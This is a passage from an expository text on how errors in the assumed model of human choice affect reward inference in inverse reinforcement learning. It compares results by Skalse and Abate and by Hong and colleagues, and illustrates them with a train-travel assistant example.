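for every such pair. The definition also requires that the learner would succeed if its model were right, and that f can explain any behaviour g might produce. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they rank all plans in the same order or, less strictly, if they agree on which plans are best.

By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is fully robust to errors in β, which Skalse and Abate call the temperature parameter. If the traveller's β is 2 and the assistant assumes 1, it infers differences in value twice as large as the real ones but still ranks her plans correctly. It would ask her too often, though, because it would overestimate her gain relative to the burden of interrupting her.

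The ranking is not robust to any other error in the model. By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any person who takes each action at least some of the time and the best one most often, such as someone who chooses correctly 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. It is not robust to the money-saver who, because of the page, usually takes the fast train. A model that assumes people always choose optimally is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard.

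Equivalence cannot distinguish a small error from a large one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace it with a distance. They call a model ε-robust if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one. Ordinary distance would be misleading because it can be large when two reward functions give the same rankings, as when every reward is multiplied by 1,000, and small when they give opposite rankings, as when all the rewards are very small and their signs are reversed.

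The STARC distance between two reward functions first removes the parts of each that never affect how plans compare in a given environment. It then scales what remains of each to length 1 and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all plans identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the distance is at most 0.5 is almost useless.

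### People who are almost indifferent

By this measure, a tiny change in behaviour can produce the largest possible error. Skalse and Abate proved that a model is robust to small changes exactly when reward functions that are far apart always lead to clearly different behaviour. Models in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, such as the Boltzmann-rational model, never satisfy this condition.

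Suppose the fast train is worth 0.01 more to the traveller than the slow one, so she takes it 50.25% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%, the assistant infers that she prefers the slow train. The distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1, but acting on the mistake reduces her true reward by only 0.01 per journey.

Requiring reward functions to have a minimum size does not solve the problem, because a reward function can be large in the parts that never affect a choice and small everywhere else. In a later, longer paper, Skalse and Abate note that their proof establishes the problem only for people who are nearly indifferent between all plans. If a designer could rule out such people and preferences of unlimited strength, then by a continuity argument, small enough changes in Boltzmann-rational behaviour would cause only small changes in the ranking.

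### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one. The theorem covers the optimal and Boltzmann-rational models in any environment where actions affect what happens next. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a nearly correct ranking.

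Suppose the traveller can go straight home, which is worth 0 to her, or stop overnight in a town on the way. The evening in the town is worth 1, and the next day's journey is worth 0. With β = 1, she stops 73% of the time. The assistant assumes that she multiplies tomorrow's value by 0.90, when in fact she multiplies it by 0.91. It can explain her choices with any number x:

- the evening is worth 1 + 0.90x
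- the next day's journey is worth −x

With the assumed discount factor, the two terms in x cancel, so the stop is worth 1 for any x. If x is 200, the evening is worth 181 and the journey −200. With her real discount factor, the stop would then be worth 181 − 182 = −1, so these values imply that she would rather go straight home.

This is the cancelling bonus and penalty described earlier, which researchers call potential shaping. It works only with the right discount factor.

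Errors about the outcomes of actions have the same effect. Suppose a journey is worth 1 to a traveller whether or not she makes her connection. The assistant assumes she has a 50% chance of making it, but the true chance is 51%. It could infer that making the connection is worth −99 and missing it is worth 101. These values average to 1 under the assumed probability but −1 under the true one.

Both examples need implausibly large values. In the overnight example, x has to exceed 100 to reverse the ranking, or 1,000 if the discount factor is wrong by only 0.001. If the assistant considered only values between −10 and 10, the stop would appear to be worth between 0.9 and 1.1. The absolute error in value would then grow gradually with the modelling error, although it could still reverse a very weak preference.

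### Why the two papers disagree

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | Between their parameters | Between their rankings of plans |
| Several rewards fit the data equally well | Ruled out by assumption | The learner might infer any of them |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over data sets | Every possible reward function |

For discounting, the assumption that only one reward function fits matters most. In the overnight example, every value of x fits equally well, which strong log-concavity does not allow. If two sets of parameters gave every action the same probability, strong log-concavity would make every action more probable at the midpoint between them, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one. Hong and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate issue and assume there is none, but it is hard to separate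 from discounting error because ambiguity lets a small error do so much damage.

The choice of distance measure explains less of this disagreement, since x = 0 and x = 200 are far apart by either measure. It matters more for the temperature, where a large error in the parameters leaves the ranking intact, and for people who are almost indifferent, where a small error in the parameters can change the ranking.

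Skalse and Abate's theorem also does not establish how likely the worst case is. The traveller's choices provide no evidence about x, so a Bayesian learner whose prior makes values in the hundreds very unlikely would rarely act on them. Skalse and Abate accept that robustness within a restricted set of rewards may be enough if the true reward very probably belongs to that set and the learner always infers a reward from it. The designer is then again relying on the hypothesis class to contain the true reward.

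Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. In simple choice problems, it requires that any change to the reward parameters would noticeably change what the person does. A choice between two trains cannot satisfy this if the assistant has to learn separate weights for speed, price and quiet, because some changes to the weights cancel out. Choices among many different trains might satisfy it on average, but if faster trains are nearly always quieter, the curvature is small and the guarantee is weak.

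### Which assumptions suit people

Hong and colleagues' assumptions are plausible when a designer knows the structure of someone's objective and needs only a few numbers, such as how much extra that person would pay to arrive an hour earlier. They are much less plausible for a learner that allows any reward function, where many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

People's biases can also be large. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of human discount rates vary widely. Many people seem to discount hyperbolically, like Alice with her unfinished paper, in which case no single discount factor is right. It is an open question whether the discounting theorem extends to such people. People also misjudge the consequences of their actions. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate the effect of inertia on moving objects and overestimate their control over random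 events.

The reassuring result about temperature applies to a person who is equally reliable in every situation. But if someone compares flights carefully and books trains in a hurry, an assistant that assumes a single β for both will underestimate how much she cares about trains relative to flights.

The bias in Hong and colleagues' first theorem is the least realistic of these premises, because nobody overrates exactly the actions that a learner happens to observe. Ordinary biases tend to push many choices in the same direction, as the order in which trains are listed on a page does.

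### From a wrong reward to a wrong decision

An error in the inferred reward does no harm until a machine acts on it, and sometimes acting on it is harmless too. In the overnight example, an assistant that keeps using the wrong discount factor of 0.90 still values the stop at 1 and books it, which is what she wants. More generally, if the assistant's model fits a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour perfectly, the action it ranks highest in each situation is the one she takes most often, which is also the best one for her. The harm comes when something changes. For example, if a designer corrects the discount factor to 0.91 without inferring the rewards again, the assistant starts sending her straight home.

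The assistant could also misjudge a new option. Suppose a late train now lets her spend the evening in the town and still get home that night. With x = 200, the assistant values the evening alone at 181, so it would pay far too much for a ticket. It could make this mistake even if the discount factor had been right, because her earlier choices never separated the evening from the journey that followed.

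Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward, rather than the loss from acting on it, because a designer may not know where a machine will use what it has learned. They note that some environments amplify small disagreements between two reward functions. The amplification has a limit if the inferred reward for every step is within η of the true one. With a discount factor of γ, the machine misjudges the value of any plan by at most η/(1 − γ), so its chosen plan is worse than the best one by at most

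2η / (1 − γ)

If η is 0.1 and γ is 0.98, this is 10. The limit is useful only if a small error in the parameters means a small error in every reward, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed.

In a single choice, a small error about value does little harm. If the page leads the assistant to infer that the fast train is worth 1.2 more to her than the slow one, when the true difference is 1, it books the wrong train only if the extra fare is worth between 1 and 1.2 to her. She then loses at most 0.2.

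STARC distance is more closely tied to loss. A small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst plans, and a large distance means a large relative loss is possible. But both facts hold only for the environment and discount factor used to calculate the distance.

The more recent result by Villin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, bounds the loss directly. The bound grows in proportion to the expert's shortfall from optimal behaviour, and more demonstrations do not remove this part of the loss. The result requires the expert to behave exactly as if she had a slightly different reward function, the same one in every environment. If she is only more or less random than the learner assumes, her shortfall grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so a 20% mismatch has up to four times the effect of a 10% one. The mismatch affects the loss here, unlike in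 Skalse and Abate's analysis, because the measure of loss includes a bonus for acting randomly.

This result describes gradual failure, but it requires a single nearby reward function, which is a demanding condition. For example, if a traveller's phone lists fast trains first and her laptop does not, she behaves as if she had different rewards on each device.

New environments add a further loss, which depends on whatever could not be learned about the reward from the earlier ones. Villin and colleagues simulated this with experts who fitted the model perfectly. The worst loss across 1,000 unfamiliar environments was about 0.18 after 100 demonstrations in one environment, but about 0.03 after 100 demonstrations spread evenly over ten varied environments. Demonstrations in varied environments can therefore prevent some of the harm that a small modelling error might otherwise cause later.

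### Conditions for gradual and abrupt failure

Together, these results suggest that failure is gradual under four conditions:

- The true reward function is in the hypothesis class, and the data single it out clearly.
- The inferred values cannot be arbitrarily large.
- The error in the human model is small in the situations that produce the data.
- The machine acts in situations where the data constrain the rewards that matter.

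The bound on regret similarly grows gradually with the error in the prior over short interactions. None of these conditions requires a perfect model of people, but checking the first and third requires some independent knowledge of what people value and how they choose.

Inference can fail abruptly when two very different reward functions explain the data almost equally well. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where moving up from the centre is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Moving up is as attractive at θ = 2 as at θ = 8, so the learner needs other evidence to tell these values apart. If that evidence is weak, a small error in the model can move the learner's estimate from one to the other.

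A short list of objectives has the same effect. With only "values speed" and "values price" on its list, the assistant switched between them when fast trains made up about 56% of a traveller's choices, so a bias that raised that share from 55% to 57% would reverse its long-run conclusion. A hypothesis class that allowed any balance between the two would avoid this jump.

An error that looks small to the designer can also have a large effect on the likelihood. For example, a few wrong entries in the out-of-date timetable led the assistant to infer that a traveller who disliked changing trains enjoyed it. The number of facts a model gets wrong is therefore a poor guide to the damage. It is more informative to ask how much each mistake changes the probability of the observed choices, and whether a very different objective would then fit those choices better.
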